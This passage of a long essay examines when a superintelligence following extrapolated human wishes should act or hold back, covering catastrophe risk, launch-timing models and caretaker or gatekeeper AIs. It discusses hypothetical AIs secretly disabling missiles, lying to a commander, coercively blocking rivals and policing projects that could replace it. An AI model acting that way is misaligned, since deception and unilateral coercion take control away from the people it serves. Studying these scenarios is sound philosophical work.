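The world also runs some risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes each year. If an AI could reduce this risk but holds back, the risk belongs in A. Nobody knows how large the risk is. At 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, over ten years and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, over fifty. At 0.1% a year, the chances would be about 1% and 5%.

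With about eight billion people alive, a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths a year, more than the 62 million from all other causes. A 0.1% yearly chance amounts to 8 million, still more than most diseases kill.

Bostrom expects the risk to rise as other dangerous technologies develop, and perhaps to jump around the time AI approaches human ability, because specialised systems could make it easier to build biological weapons or help start a major war. If so, abstaining would be most dangerous in the years when people first have a superintelligence to ask for help.

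The AI should count only the risk that it could remove by acting. If it could halve a 1% annual risk, abstaining would leave that risk half a percentage point higher each year. It should also subtract any risk that its intervention would create, for instance if a government launched missiles to stop it from disarming the country. Whether extrapolated wishes would even conflict about preventing a catastrophe is a separate question.

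### Other AI projects

The loss from not launching a superintelligence also depends on how far behind its rivals are. Nobody can measure that gap for an AI that does not exist, but today's models give a rough idea of it.

Researchers often compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was about three months in October 2025. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

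The British government's AI Security Institute also found that open-weight models trail the best models in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The true gaps may be larger, since *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch's estimate of four months into nearly eight.

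These gaps suggest that if an AI abstains before launch, a rival might catch up in months rather than years. The nearest rival could be even closer, because it might be another company with a closed model. Bostrom thinks the current leader is ahead by "a small number of months". But a project whose AI was already improving itself could pull away from its rivals, and governments could slow everyone down.

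Suppose a rival is certain to launch if the first project doesn't, and the rival's AI is as likely to gain 10 as to lose 100. The rival's launch would lose 45 on average, so A is 45 and the threshold is 55/110, or 0.5. This equals the rival's own probability of success because, whenever a rival will certainly act instead, the formula reduces to whether the first project is more likely to succeed than the rival. A project with a 30% chance of success should still hold back, even though letting the rival launch is bad.

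This reasoning is dangerous if everybody uses it. Imagine two projects, each of which believes that it has an 80% chance of success and that the other has a 50% chance. If each expects the other to launch, the threshold for launching is 0.5, so both launch. If each could trust the other to wait, and nothing else would go wrong in the meantime, A would be zero and the threshold would be 0.91, so both would wait. Part of the loss from abstaining therefore comes from other people's refusal to abstain, and an agreement to wait could remove that part. Bostrom suggests that two countries in a close race could suspend their largest training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

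### Mistakes nobody can undo

The best reason to abstain despite these harms is that a superintelligence's mistakes could be permanent. The worse the possible failure, the less the ordinary harm from abstaining matters. If the vaccine could kill a million people rather than 100,000, L would be 1,000, and with A still at 50, the AI would need to be 94% sure before acting. If it could kill ten million, the AI would need to be 99.4% sure.

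*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes an extreme version of this argument. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across our local group of galaxies and its neighbours could support so many people that each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same calculation, waiting 50 years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by only five millionths of a percentage point.

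This would justify almost any amount of waiting, if waiting reduces the total risk. If the world faces a 1% risk every year that only the AI can remove, a 50-year wait adds about 39 percentage points of risk, so it is justified only if it reduces the risk from the AI's own actions by more than that. In the formula, a 39% chance of losing 10,000 by abstaining makes A 3,900, and the confidence the AI needs drops from 99.4% to 61%. *Astronomical Waste* ranks safety above speed but does not rank inaction above action, because inaction can also end in extinction.

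The 2003 argument also depends on giving full weight to people who do not yet exist. Bostrom pointed out that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to weigh the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the view that puts existing people first, which is why the two papers seem to give opposite advice. According to a note to the online version, he had also planned to analyse the view that gives future people full weight, but left it out for length.

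### What waiting can buy

Waiting has a further benefit when the AI can learn something in the meantime. Suppose a test on volunteers on a remote island would show for certain whether its vaccine works. The AI thinks the vaccine has a 50% chance of working, and the epidemic will kill 50,000 people if nobody stops it. Releasing the vaccine now has an expected loss of 45, and abstaining has a loss of 50. If the AI tests first, it gains 10 if the vaccine works, and it abstains and loses 50 if the vaccine fails. The expected loss is then 20, plus the deaths caused by the delay. Economists call this benefit option value, because the AI keeps the choice open until it knows more.

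Delay causes extra deaths only if the vaccine works, since otherwise the AI could not have saved those people. An AI that is 50% sure the vaccine works should therefore run the test even if nearly all the epidemic's deaths would happen during the delay. An AI that is 90% sure should run it only if fewer than about 5,600 people would die during the delay.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, finds a similar pattern in a simpler case. An AI agent scores 1 for reporting a well-founded conclusion, −1 for reporting an ill-founded one and 0 for keeping quiet. It can also check the conclusion first, which lowers its score by 0.2. If q is the probability that the conclusion is well-founded, reporting is worth 2q − 1 on average and checking is worth q − 0.2, so checking is the best choice when q is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the check is too unlikely to change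 what the agent does to be worth the 0.2.

Bostrom (2026) works out how long to wait before launching a superintelligence if safety research steadily reduces the danger. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln [ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. He sets m₀ and m₁, the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

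Suppose the risk today is 20%. If research halves it every year, the formula gives a best delay of about 2.6 years, and the risk at launch is 3.4%. If research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, and the risk at launch is still nearly 19%. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, waiting is not worthwhile, because more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save. Very fast progress also shortens the delay, because the risk soon becomes small.

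*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a simpler rule for someone who cares only about humankind's survival. As Bostrom summarises it, the rule is to launch when the yearly proportional improvement in safety equals the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose that yearly risk is 1%. If another year of work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 93%, waiting is better, because 0.93 × 0.99 is about 0.92, which is more than 0.90. If it would raise the chance from 98% to 98.5%, launching now is better, because 0.985 × 0.99 is about 0.975, which is less than 0.98. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

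These models are about launching an AI, but they also apply to one that is already running and abstains on a single matter. The case for waiting then depends on how quickly it brings an answer. If the AI is still extrapolating, or people are debating the matter and changing their minds, the conflict may clear up within a few years. If people have settled philosophies that no argument will change, r is zero, so the AI learns nothing by waiting and nothing offsets the deaths that occur during the wait.

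Bostrom also expects a pause to be most useful just after a superintelligence exists and before anyone lets it act freely, because researchers can then study the real system. He guesses that the fastest safety progress would last weeks to months and that fairly fast progress might continue for another year. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. This supports something like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who examines the AI's predictions before launch, much more than it supports an AI that abstains for decades.

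### When waiting loses options

Waiting keeps an option open only if it will still be available later. If the AI put off a treatment for ageing, it could still offer it in ten years, but by then hundreds of millions of people who might have chosen it would have died.

Other people's actions can also be permanent. AISI, the British institute that measured the cyber gap, warns that releasing a dangerous open-weight model creates an irreversible risk of misuse, since nobody can recall the copies. It describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. An AI that could help the defenders but abstained until those months had passed could not make up for it later.

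Waiting can also become a habit. Bostrom describes people who resolve to swim but put it off each day because the water is cold. Repeated delay could also happen without anyone being irrational. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few decades. Bostrom thinks competition would normally end this, and he worries most about a single dominant actor with broad discretion over timing.

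A superintelligence without rivals would be such an actor. Competition would not force it to reconsider, and it would not grow old or fall ill while it waited. A possible remedy comes from Bostrom's models of safety testing, in which researchers test the AI each time their work has reduced its risk by another 20%, launch soon if it keeps passing, and wait longer if it keeps failing. They decide in advance which results would end the wait, but they don't commit to a date. An abstaining AI could follow a similar policy on each contested matter. It could extrapolate people's wishes again on a schedule, and ask living people to decide if deaths during the wait reached a limit it had set.

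## Would extrapolated wishes agree on preventing catastrophes?

These harms arise only if people's extrapolated wishes about a catastrophe conflict, and defenders of CEV can reply that those wishes would agree. People differ about many things, but almost nobody wants to die in an epidemic. An AI that held back only where people differ would still protect them from the dangers they all fear. It would abstain on matters like pizza toppings, where abstaining does little harm.

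### Emergency first aid

Yudkowsky expected the AI to begin with "emergency first aid", a small set of measures that people's possible future selves would mostly support. He guessed that the more obvious the need for a measure, the more likely people's wishes about it were to converge. He therefore thought the AI might not need detailed models of anybody, and that crude guesses about individuals could be enough to predict some of what they would want.

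Agreement on preventing catastrophes does not require most people to be nice. When Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people are nice, he still expected "ordinary selfishness" to stop the other 80% from voting themselves into hell. Selfish people likewise have a reason to want an epidemic stopped if it could kill anyone.

But selfishness gives people a reason to prevent only the dangers that would reach them. A nuclear war between two distant countries might threaten only a small part of humankind. If everyone else were indifferent, the strong wish of those under threat could still be enough for the AI to prevent the war, because nobody would wish otherwise. It might not be enough if many other people stood to gain from the war.

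Most of what an AI could do about a catastrophe falls between Arbital's two examples, the paperclip-making machine and the pizza toppings. To stop the machine, the AI would have to do something to its builders, and the builders' neighbours may disagree about what the AI should be allowed to do.

### Agreeing on the end but not the means

Suppose a lethal pathogen is about to spread, and 100 people all want the AI to stop it. Three measures would work, and the people's extrapolated wishes about them are as follows.

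| Measure | People who like it best | People who prefer it to the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Watching every laboratory | 40 | 75 |
| Vaccinating everyone, willing or not | 35 | 80 |
| Closing all borders | 25 | 95 |

If the AI looks for people's favourite measure, it finds no agreement, because none of the three is the favourite of even half of them. If it checks whether people would rather have each measure than the outbreak, all three pass easily, and only five people object to closing the borders. The wishes are the same in both cases, so the result depends on which comparison the designers chose. Yudkowsky's guess that people would accept a good enough solution, even if it is nobody's favourite, supports using the comparison with the outbreak.

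That comparison works well here because the outbreak is certain. If there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outbreak each year, people would be choosing between certain surveillance and a small risk, and many of the 75 could reasonably prefer the risk. Extrapolation would not necessarily remove this disagreement. In Arbital's version, extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, but if the AI knows only that the chance is 1 in 1,000, they can still disagree about how much privacy to give up to avoid an outbreak.

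The need for a measure is most obvious at the last minute, but many measures have to start years earlier to work, which is a problem for emergency first aid. A superintelligence could probably wait longer than human emergency services and still act in time, though how much longer depends on the danger.

### A pathogen

To prevent an engineered pandemic, the AI might monitor every place where someone could alter a virus. Some objections to this would probably not survive extrapolation. People might fear that officials would misuse the records or that false alarms would ruin innocent biologists, but better-informed people would know whether these predictions were true.

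Other people may think it wrong to watch anyone without consent, even if the watcher is discreet and never makes a mistake. Yudkowsky says he was once a libertarian who would have ruled out even the slightest contact without consent, but further thought left him unsure. He considers the possibility that 5% of people, perhaps including him, would be pure libertarians after extrapolation. He also imagines a majority that fears the tyranny of the majority so much that it forbids all such contact. Objectors with a settled philosophy would have more influence than their numbers alone would give them, because coherence depends on how firmly people hold their wishes.

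Under Yudkowsky's 2004 rule, the AI needs wider agreement for actions that close off more of the future. Stopping one pathogen release closes off very little, but monitoring every laboratory forever rules out all futures in which biologists work unobserved, so the AI would need much wider agreement to do it.

The AI could also choose narrower means, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring only the laboratories that keep the most dangerous viruses, or developing vaccines in advance so that a release would do little damage. Few people would have grounds to object to a vaccine they were free to refuse. The AI could probably do a great deal to reduce the risk from pathogens even if people never agreed on surveillance.

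### Nuclear war

Hardly anyone would choose a nuclear war, but disarming the states that could start one is more controversial. Citizens of a small country with a large, hostile neighbour might object that only their nuclear weapons prevent an invasion. Part of this objection is factual, and better-informed people would know whether the weapons deter anybody. An AI strong enough to disarm every state could probably prevent the invasion as well.

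The citizens might answer that they don't want a machine to guarantee their safety. A country that can't defend itself depends on whoever protects it, and some people would rather accept a small risk of war than live with that dependence. This is a view about self-government, and learning more facts may not change it.

Disarmament would also help some countries more than others. If the AI removed every nuclear weapon, the states with the largest conventional armies would gain power over the rest. Everyone might accept disarmament on some terms but disagree about which terms they want.

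Under the 2004 rule, the AI would need relatively little agreement to block a nuclear launch, because doing so rules out one war and leaves almost everything else open. Dismantling every arsenal would require much more agreement, because it would close off every future that contains a nuclear power. The AI might then also have to settle the disputes that the weapons had kept in check. The rule therefore seems to imply that the AI should let states keep their missiles but prevent any from landing.

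However, blocking launches is closer to disarming states than it seems. Missiles deter nobody once people know they will never reach their targets. A government that learned its missiles would be blocked would have almost the same complaint as one that had lost them, and if the AI kept the blocking secret, it would be deceiving every nuclear state.

Sometimes the AI could prevent a catastrophe in a less contentious way. If a false alarm were about to start a war, it could tell both governments that no missiles were coming. After extrapolation, probably only people who wanted the war would object.

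### A second superintelligence

The danger in Arbital's example is a paperclip-making machine, and people should agree more firmly on preventing a murderous superintelligence than on almost anything else. But to be sure that nobody built one, the AI might have to inspect AI research worldwide for as long as computers existed.

Extrapolation could win over some objectors. A developer who thought her own system was harmless would change her mind if she learned that it would kill everyone. But other people might want several superintelligences, so that none could rule alone, and they would see an AI that polices other projects as part of the danger. They could point out that this AI would be deciding whether to stop projects that might replace it. Still others might think that creating new kinds of minds is among the best things people could do, and reject a permanent ban even if it made everyone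 safer.

The 2004 rule requires little agreement to rule out a paperclip maker, but it would require a great deal to rule out every other superintelligence, because every remaining future would then contain either this AI or something it allowed. Such a ban comes close to the kind of irreversible step that Yudkowsky did not want a starting procedure to take.

Under a narrower policy, the AI would inspect only projects near completion and stop those that would kill people. It would have to distinguish dangerous designs from merely different ones in time to act. It could seize a vial or block a missile at a late stage, but a rival superintelligence that was already running might be too strong to stop. Waiting until the need is obvious is therefore riskiest with rival superintelligences, and early measures against them would be among the most controversial.

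### Why wishes might converge

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why extrapolated people would agree more than people do today. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, and others from failing to think of a better solution. People also have wishes they would not want counted, and impulses that would matter less to them if they were more like the people they wish they were.

Arbital adds two examples. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes for what seem like good motives might stop after seeing how much of the campaign came from bitterness towards people who wear them.

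Hatreds may also cancel out while goodwill adds up. Yudkowsky points out that the Catholics and Protestants of Belfast hated each other, so their wishes pulled in opposite directions. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other.

Hatreds cancel only when they are mutual and about equally strong. If 90% of people hated a 1% minority that only wanted to be left alone, the minority's wishes would cancel almost none of that hatred. Extrapolation would have to remove it, for instance by showing the majority that their hatred rested on lies.

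People who wish humanity well also agree more about ends than about means. A pacifist in Gandhi's tradition might refuse to let the AI use force against someone about to release a virus, while someone who loves humankind just as much might insist on it.

People who disagree about means might agree on a way of choosing between them. In an example from Arbital, two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if the other programmed his figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that worked out the answer from evidence by rules they shared. Arbital notes that it is easier to agree on such a method before it has produced an answer. Once the AI had announced that it would inspect laboratories, for example, people who opposed inspections would know that the method they had agreed to had gone against them.

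### Why they might not

In 2008, a reader named Marcello pressed the objection about the order of arguments, and added that people's mood on hearing an argument could also affect whether they came to trust it. One reply is Yudkowsky's suggestion to compare many orders.

Another possible reply is that people who learn about this effect will dislike having values that depend on accidents, and will keep thinking until they find values that don't. That may work for some people, but nobody has shown that everyone has such values to find. A person might reach any of several stable sets of values, or keep changing their mind forever as they return to old arguments.

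The order in which people see moral dilemmas affects how they judge them, and it can influence which general principles they accept afterwards. This is true even of professional ethicists with doctorates in philosophy. These effects might fade with longer thought, since judging a few invented dilemmas in one sitting is very different from reflecting for decades.

The order in which people hear arguments threatens their agreement about means much more than their agreement about ends. It is hard to imagine an order that would persuade most people that all life should end. However, someone who read about secret police and then about epidemics might oppose laboratory surveillance but accept it after reading about them in the reverse order. An AI that acted only where every order gave the same result would probably stop the release of a virus but take no action on surveillance.

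People could also disagree with each other even if each of them had settled views. Philosophers say a person has reached "reflective equilibrium" when their general principles fit their judgments about particular cases. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community whose members were each certain to reach this state. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the members to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how they deliberated. This gives some reason to doubt that people would come to agree simply by growing up "farther together", although real people influence one another in more ways than agents in a model do.

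Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that moral disagreement is only misunderstanding. They think CEV implies that people disagree only because they lack information, computing power, time to think or the will to follow their better selves. In their view, members of a society can disagree about basic values and still live together because they share ways of settling conflicts, such as norms, courts and legislatures. They doubt that different cultures share a common core of morality, and think that any morality able to please everyone would have very little content.

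This criticism is partly unfair to CEV. Leibo and colleagues read Yudkowsky's story about the al-Qaeda programmers as one in which fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share a single extrapolated volition, but the characters actually agree on a procedure for finding out what people want. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether cautious projects with different values would have anything left to fight over.

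Their doubts do apply to his guess that people would agree about emergencies. In a footnote, Leibo and colleagues say that people disagree even about the goal of stopping AI from "killing every human", because some would rather spend the money on caring for the sick, preventing dangerous concentrations of power or protecting what they hold sacred. These people disagree about how to use scarce resources now, which doesn't show that any of them want AI to kill them. A superintelligence could probably protect everyone without taking money from hospitals. But this is another case in which a widely shared goal becomes controversial once somebody proposes a way to reach it.

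Leibo and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts. For example, the case for policing all AI research rests on a long chain of hypotheticals, and many communities distrust any argument of that kind because such arguments often fail and leave room for wishful thinking.

CEV extrapolates what people would want if they "thought faster", but the designers have to decide what counts as thinking better. If they made everyone reason like a statistician, people might agree about policing AI research only because they had been made to think alike. This worry seems weaker for a virus in a vial, where the argument for acting is short.

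### What if everyone had to agree?

In an online discussion in 2012, a defender of CEV proposed a stricter version. The AI would extrapolate each living person's wishes separately, fulfil those that everyone shared, and otherwise interfere as little as possible. He expected the shared wishes to include the survival of humankind. He asked a critic to agree that this "unanimous CEV" would at least be safe, because if he was wrong about the shared wishes, the worst problem was "that it may just stand there doing nothing".

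The critic did not accept this. He thought the worst outcome was an AI that used a faulty method of extrapolation and confidently pursued something everybody hated. Requiring unanimity protects people from the AI only if the AI correctly identifies what they want.

Another critic in the discussion thought requiring unanimity would leave the AI almost nothing to do. He would rather have an AI that served more wishes of fewer people, provided he was one of them, and he expected any team capable of building such an AI to feel the same.

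If one person in a million sincerely wanted humankind to die out, there would be about 8,000 such people, and a rule of unanimity would let any one of them veto efforts to prevent extinction. Critics mentioned a man who claimed to want human extinction because the universe would be better without us, and believers who look forward to a prophesied end of the world. The defender thought that some of these people were lying or joking and that others would change their minds if they knew more. He was willing to ignore anyone whose values were completely incompatible with the truth, but excluding people on that basis would let the designers decide whose wishes counted.

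This problem is smaller in Yudkowsky's 2004 version because it requires strong agreement rather than unanimity. A few thousand extinctionists would not stop the AI from preventing an epidemic. But the AI might do nothing even if there were no extinctionists, since people with ordinary values could disagree about every effective means of prevention.

A critic also asked why anyone sure of what CEV would decide should bother with the extrapolation. If CEV's defenders are confident that people would want the AI to stop plagues, they should be about equally willing to write that into the AI directly. Yudkowsky's general reason for not writing in such rules is that he would get some of them wrong. That is a good reason to leave out a detailed bill of rights, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule against letting a virus kill a billion people.

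### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a machine-learning workshop paper, propose writing a "floor" of requirements directly into the AI. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but it may not violate factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness to get a better result. The AI refuses a task only as a last resort, when there is no permitted way to carry it out.

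They make this proposal because they distrust people's current preferences. They report that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. An AI that copied such preferences would help preserve them.

CEV also goes beyond current preferences, but Kazeev and Phan object that it still makes the right answer depend on what people would want, so designers have to solve the whole extrapolation problem first. They argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal, so an AI can respect them without knowing people's final values. Extrapolated people who "knew more" and "thought faster" would need accuracy and competence anyway.

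The two designs could act differently in an emergency. Suppose a commander is about to launch a nuclear missile on a genuine order, and the AI could stop him by claiming that the order was a hoax. An AI following CEV would tell this lie if extrapolated humankind approved of it. An AI bound by the floor could argue with the commander or refuse to help, but it could not lie to him, however many lives were at stake. If it had secretly disabled governments' missiles, it also could not assure them that the missiles worked.

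The floor contains no duty to prevent catastrophes, and Kazeev and Phan describe the legal limit mainly as a ban on helping people evade or corrupt the law. If a health ministry asked the AI to design a lawful system for monitoring laboratories, the AI should do it well, but without a request the floor would not require it to intervene. Disarming a foreign state by force or inspecting research without legal authority would probably be illegal, so the AI would have to refuse. This is a reasonable design for an assistant that answers requests, but it does not replace agreement about what a superintelligence should do on its own initiative.

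Designers could add a rule requiring the AI to prevent certain catastrophes, which would turn it into something like a caretaker AI. Such a rule probably would not fit the floor, because Kazeev and Phan include only requirements that people can check against something other than their preferences. Anyone can count the deaths in an epidemic, but the count does not settle how much privacy people should give up to prevent it. By Kazeev and Phan's own test, that is a legitimate disagreement about values, where they want the AI to present the range of reasonable views instead of imposing one.

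## What can an AI do besides imposing an answer or doing nothing?

An assistant can stop after laying out the range of reasonable views on ageing, but a superintelligence that could end ageing also has to settle what happens while people disagree. Suppose that 70% of extrapolated humankind wants ageing to end, and 30% firmly objects to the society that would result. Writers have proposed several policies between curing everybody and not intervening.

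### Keeping options open

Following Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open can require an AI to act, because options also close by themselves. In an Arbital thought experiment, the AI does nothing for a thousand years, by which time everyone may have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. To keep other futures open to those people, the AI would have had to warn them or guarantee them a way back.

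In the ageing dispute, two options are closing at once. Everyone who dies loses the option of a longer life. The option of a society in which everybody ages disappears when some company starts selling a good treatment. To preserve both, the AI would have to do at least three things before people decided:

- It would develop a treatment, so that people could have it as soon as they chose it.
- It would try to keep the dying available for the decision, perhaps by freezing them in the hope of reviving them later.
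- It would stop everyone else from releasing a treatment.

The last of these is coercive, and many people would object to it. But without it, a drug company would decide the matter for everyone, in favour of the 70%.

The AI might do better to offer a treatment that works only while people keep taking it. Anyone could later stop and age again, but nobody can reverse a death, so offering the treatment seems to close fewer options than withholding it. The 30% can fairly reply that people who have lived to 300 are unlikely to vote for dying at 80. The treatment would change the wishes of the people who had yet to decide, so an ageing society would remain possible but nobody would choose it.

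An AI therefore can't preserve every option, and somebody has to tell it which ones to prioritize. The policy also works only if people eventually decide. They probably will if their wishes are merely unsettled, but when both sides have settled philosophies, as in this case, the AI could be holding the question open for centuries.

### A caretaker with a list

People could also give the AI a short list of jobs and leave everything else to themselves. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a caretaker AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. It would protect people from their own technology for up to 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary, and then hand over to a more intelligent AI. In the meantime, people could work out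 what kind of superintelligence they wanted.

He argues that technology lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, that nobody can realistically stop it from advancing, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. He dislikes the idea and compares the Nanny to government, which he finds offensive but necessary.

Besides preventing disasters, the Nanny's built-in goals include helping to abolish disease, scarcity and "involuntary human death", so Goertzel has settled the ageing dispute before anyone switches the Nanny on. Because the goal covers only involuntary death, each person remains free to die, but the 30% get nothing of what they want for society as a whole. Another goal strongly discourages the Nanny from doing anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, but 30% is far short of that. If 80%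 opposed ending ageing, the two goals would conflict, and Goertzel does not rank them.

Goertzel also describes his hopes for after the 200 years, which include making copies of himself, some of whom would never die. Many people would like that too, but a designer who thought that death gives life meaning would have hoped for different things.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which a "gatekeeper" AI's only job is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, interfering as little as necessary. People live among robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and technological progress is "forever stymied".

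The gatekeeper would never act on ageing directly, but its designers could still decide who wins without thinking about ageing at all. The 70% will get what they want if human scientists and their robots can find a cure, but if finding one takes a superintelligence, the gatekeeper has ruled it out for good and the 30% will get their way.

**Who writes the list?** A Nanny would need something like a world government, which Goertzel thinks could come about in two ways. One party could install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do today. Either way, most people would have no say in which catastrophes go on the list.

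The designers could instead extrapolate everybody's wishes and list whatever people agreed to prevent. This would be fairer, but it would require a working method of extrapolation, and one attraction of a caretaker is that the designers can build it without one. They would also still have to decide how to prevent the things on the list, since people may agree on the list but not on the methods.

Critics doubt that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a full superintelligence. The reference entry *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's Nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for a simpler, more humanlike caretaker.

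Goertzel replies that a system that mostly leaves its own goals and intelligence alone avoids the hardest problem, keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement. He admits that nobody can specify the goals perfectly, so he would have the Nanny allow for the possibility that it has misinterpreted them, though it could misinterpret that instruction too.

A mistake in the list would last as long as the caretaker, so people could live under a wrong rule for two hundred years. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

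### One task first, CEV later

Yudkowsky has a narrower plan, which is to give the first advanced AI one limited task and leave CEV for the second AI. According to Arbital, CEV then answers the question of what people will try next once they are out of immediate danger, which they can discuss beforehand.

The order has an advantage in a dispute like the one about ageing, because both sides can accept the method before either knows it has lost. Arbital suggests that people set up commitments or checks and balances now, so that whoever eventually builds the second AI is still working on CEV.

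The plan gives no date for the second AI's arrival. Until then, ageing continues, and at the present rate more than 1.2 billion people would die of all causes over a gap of 20 years. The first AI could shorten the gap by helping with safety research, but it would become less limited as it did more.

The people who control the first AI might also not want to hand anything over. If its task was to stop all rival projects, nobody else can build the second AI without their permission. They may keep sincerely believing that the extrapolation needs a few more years of work. An earlier commitment restrains them only if somebody else can enforce it.

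### Different rules in different places

When people disagree, an AI could let each group have what it wants. With ageing, for example, it could give the treatment to people who want it and let the others live by their own rules elsewhere.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) describes an extreme version of this idea. Each person would get a private utopia based on their own extrapolated volition and an AI advocate to represent them. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, such as "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using one utopia as a weapon against another.

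Separate territories could settle much of the ageing dispute, because many people care mainly about how they and their families live, but three disputes would remain.

- **Children and people who change their minds.** A child born in the ageing territory did not choose it. If she may leave at 70, she probably will, and the founders will have a society whose members stay mortal only while they are young. If she may not leave, the territory is holding her there until she dies.
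- **Shared resources.** Suppose every couple in the ageless territory has two children, 30 years apart from their own births, and nobody dies. A population that begins with three generations will have 13 after 300 years, more than four times as many people. Sooner or later it will want land or energy that the other territory also wants.
- **Wishes about other people's territories.** Some of the 30% may think that an ageless society is wrong anywhere, just as most people would object to slavery in a country they never visit.

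Roko partly concedes the last point. He expects people to haggle over what rights should apply in everybody's utopia, and agrees that some have preferences about the whole universe, but he thinks those preferences matter much less to people than having a place of their own. A reader commenting on Arbital argued the opposite, that for anyone who cares about others, preferences about the world at large are the important ones, and that they almost always conflict because acting on any of them uses up resources.

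For disputes that remain, Roko suggests a simulated war. If one person spends resources on an activity, an opponent can stop it by giving up an equal amount, and both amounts are destroyed. Since both sides lose, they have a reason to negotiate. If resources are divided equally among people, the 70% hold 70 units and the 30% hold 30. The 30% could block 30 units' worth of treatment, but they would have nothing left while the others still had 40, so they would do it only if they cared about almost nothing else.

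Thomas Cederborg pointed out in the discussion under Roko's post that such people are the difficulty. Ten people with modest needs could each give up nine-tenths of their share to destroy everything that nine others own. They could also threaten to do this unless the nine changed how they lived.

Cederborg's deeper objection is that an advocate can do terrible harm without breaking the baseline rules. Suppose Bob has nothing against anyone, but his morality says that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Under those rules, Bob's advocate may not torture anybody and may create only minds that consent to exist. So it creates a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist, consents enthusiastically, and then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. Steve regards this being as himself.

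The designers could add a rule against this trick, but the advocate is cleverer than they are and would find another. Cederborg concludes that it is better not to build AIs that aim to hurt Steve than to build them and try to constrain them. Roko answered that advocates should know nothing about people outside their own client's utopia, but admitted that he had no fully satisfactory solution.

### Lotteries

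Arbital allows a coin toss only at the end of a search. If two people want juice and the AI can bring just one kind, it should first look for a safe juice that both would like. If there is none, it should find juices that one person likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and toss a coin to decide whose favourite to bring, so that the loser still gets something tolerable.

If a lottery about ageing gave each person one ticket, there would be a 70% chance that the AI ended ageing and a 30% chance that it left everything as it is. The juice example supports tossing a coin when both sides could accept losing, but here the 5.6 billion people who wanted the treatment could lose decades or centuries of life on a single draw.

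Drawing lots also ignores how strongly people feel. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* illustrates this with a person who is torn between several moral theories and picks one at random. Under one theory, punching somebody scores 0.0002 and not punching them scores 0.0001. Under all the others, punching scores 0 and not punching scores 1,000. If the draw picks the first theory, the person punches somebody, even though that theory barely favours it and all the others strongly oppose it.

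One possible repair is to let the lottery switch from the theory it drew to another, with a probability that depends on how strongly the other theory prefers a different option. For ageing, the AI would have to compare the strength of an 85-year-old's wish to live with that of a philosopher's worry about a society without generations. If it could do that convincingly, it might not need a lottery.

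The schedule matters as much as the odds, so whoever sets it largely decides the result. With a draw every ten years, the 30% have less than a 3% chance (0.3³) of winning three times in a row. Once the 70% win, people will probably never give the treatment up, so repeated draws are almost certain to end ageing eventually. A single draw gives the 30% a much better chance.

The 30% also have no obvious reason to agree to a lottery, because they already have what they want as long as the AI does nothing.

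### Bargaining, and what happens without a deal

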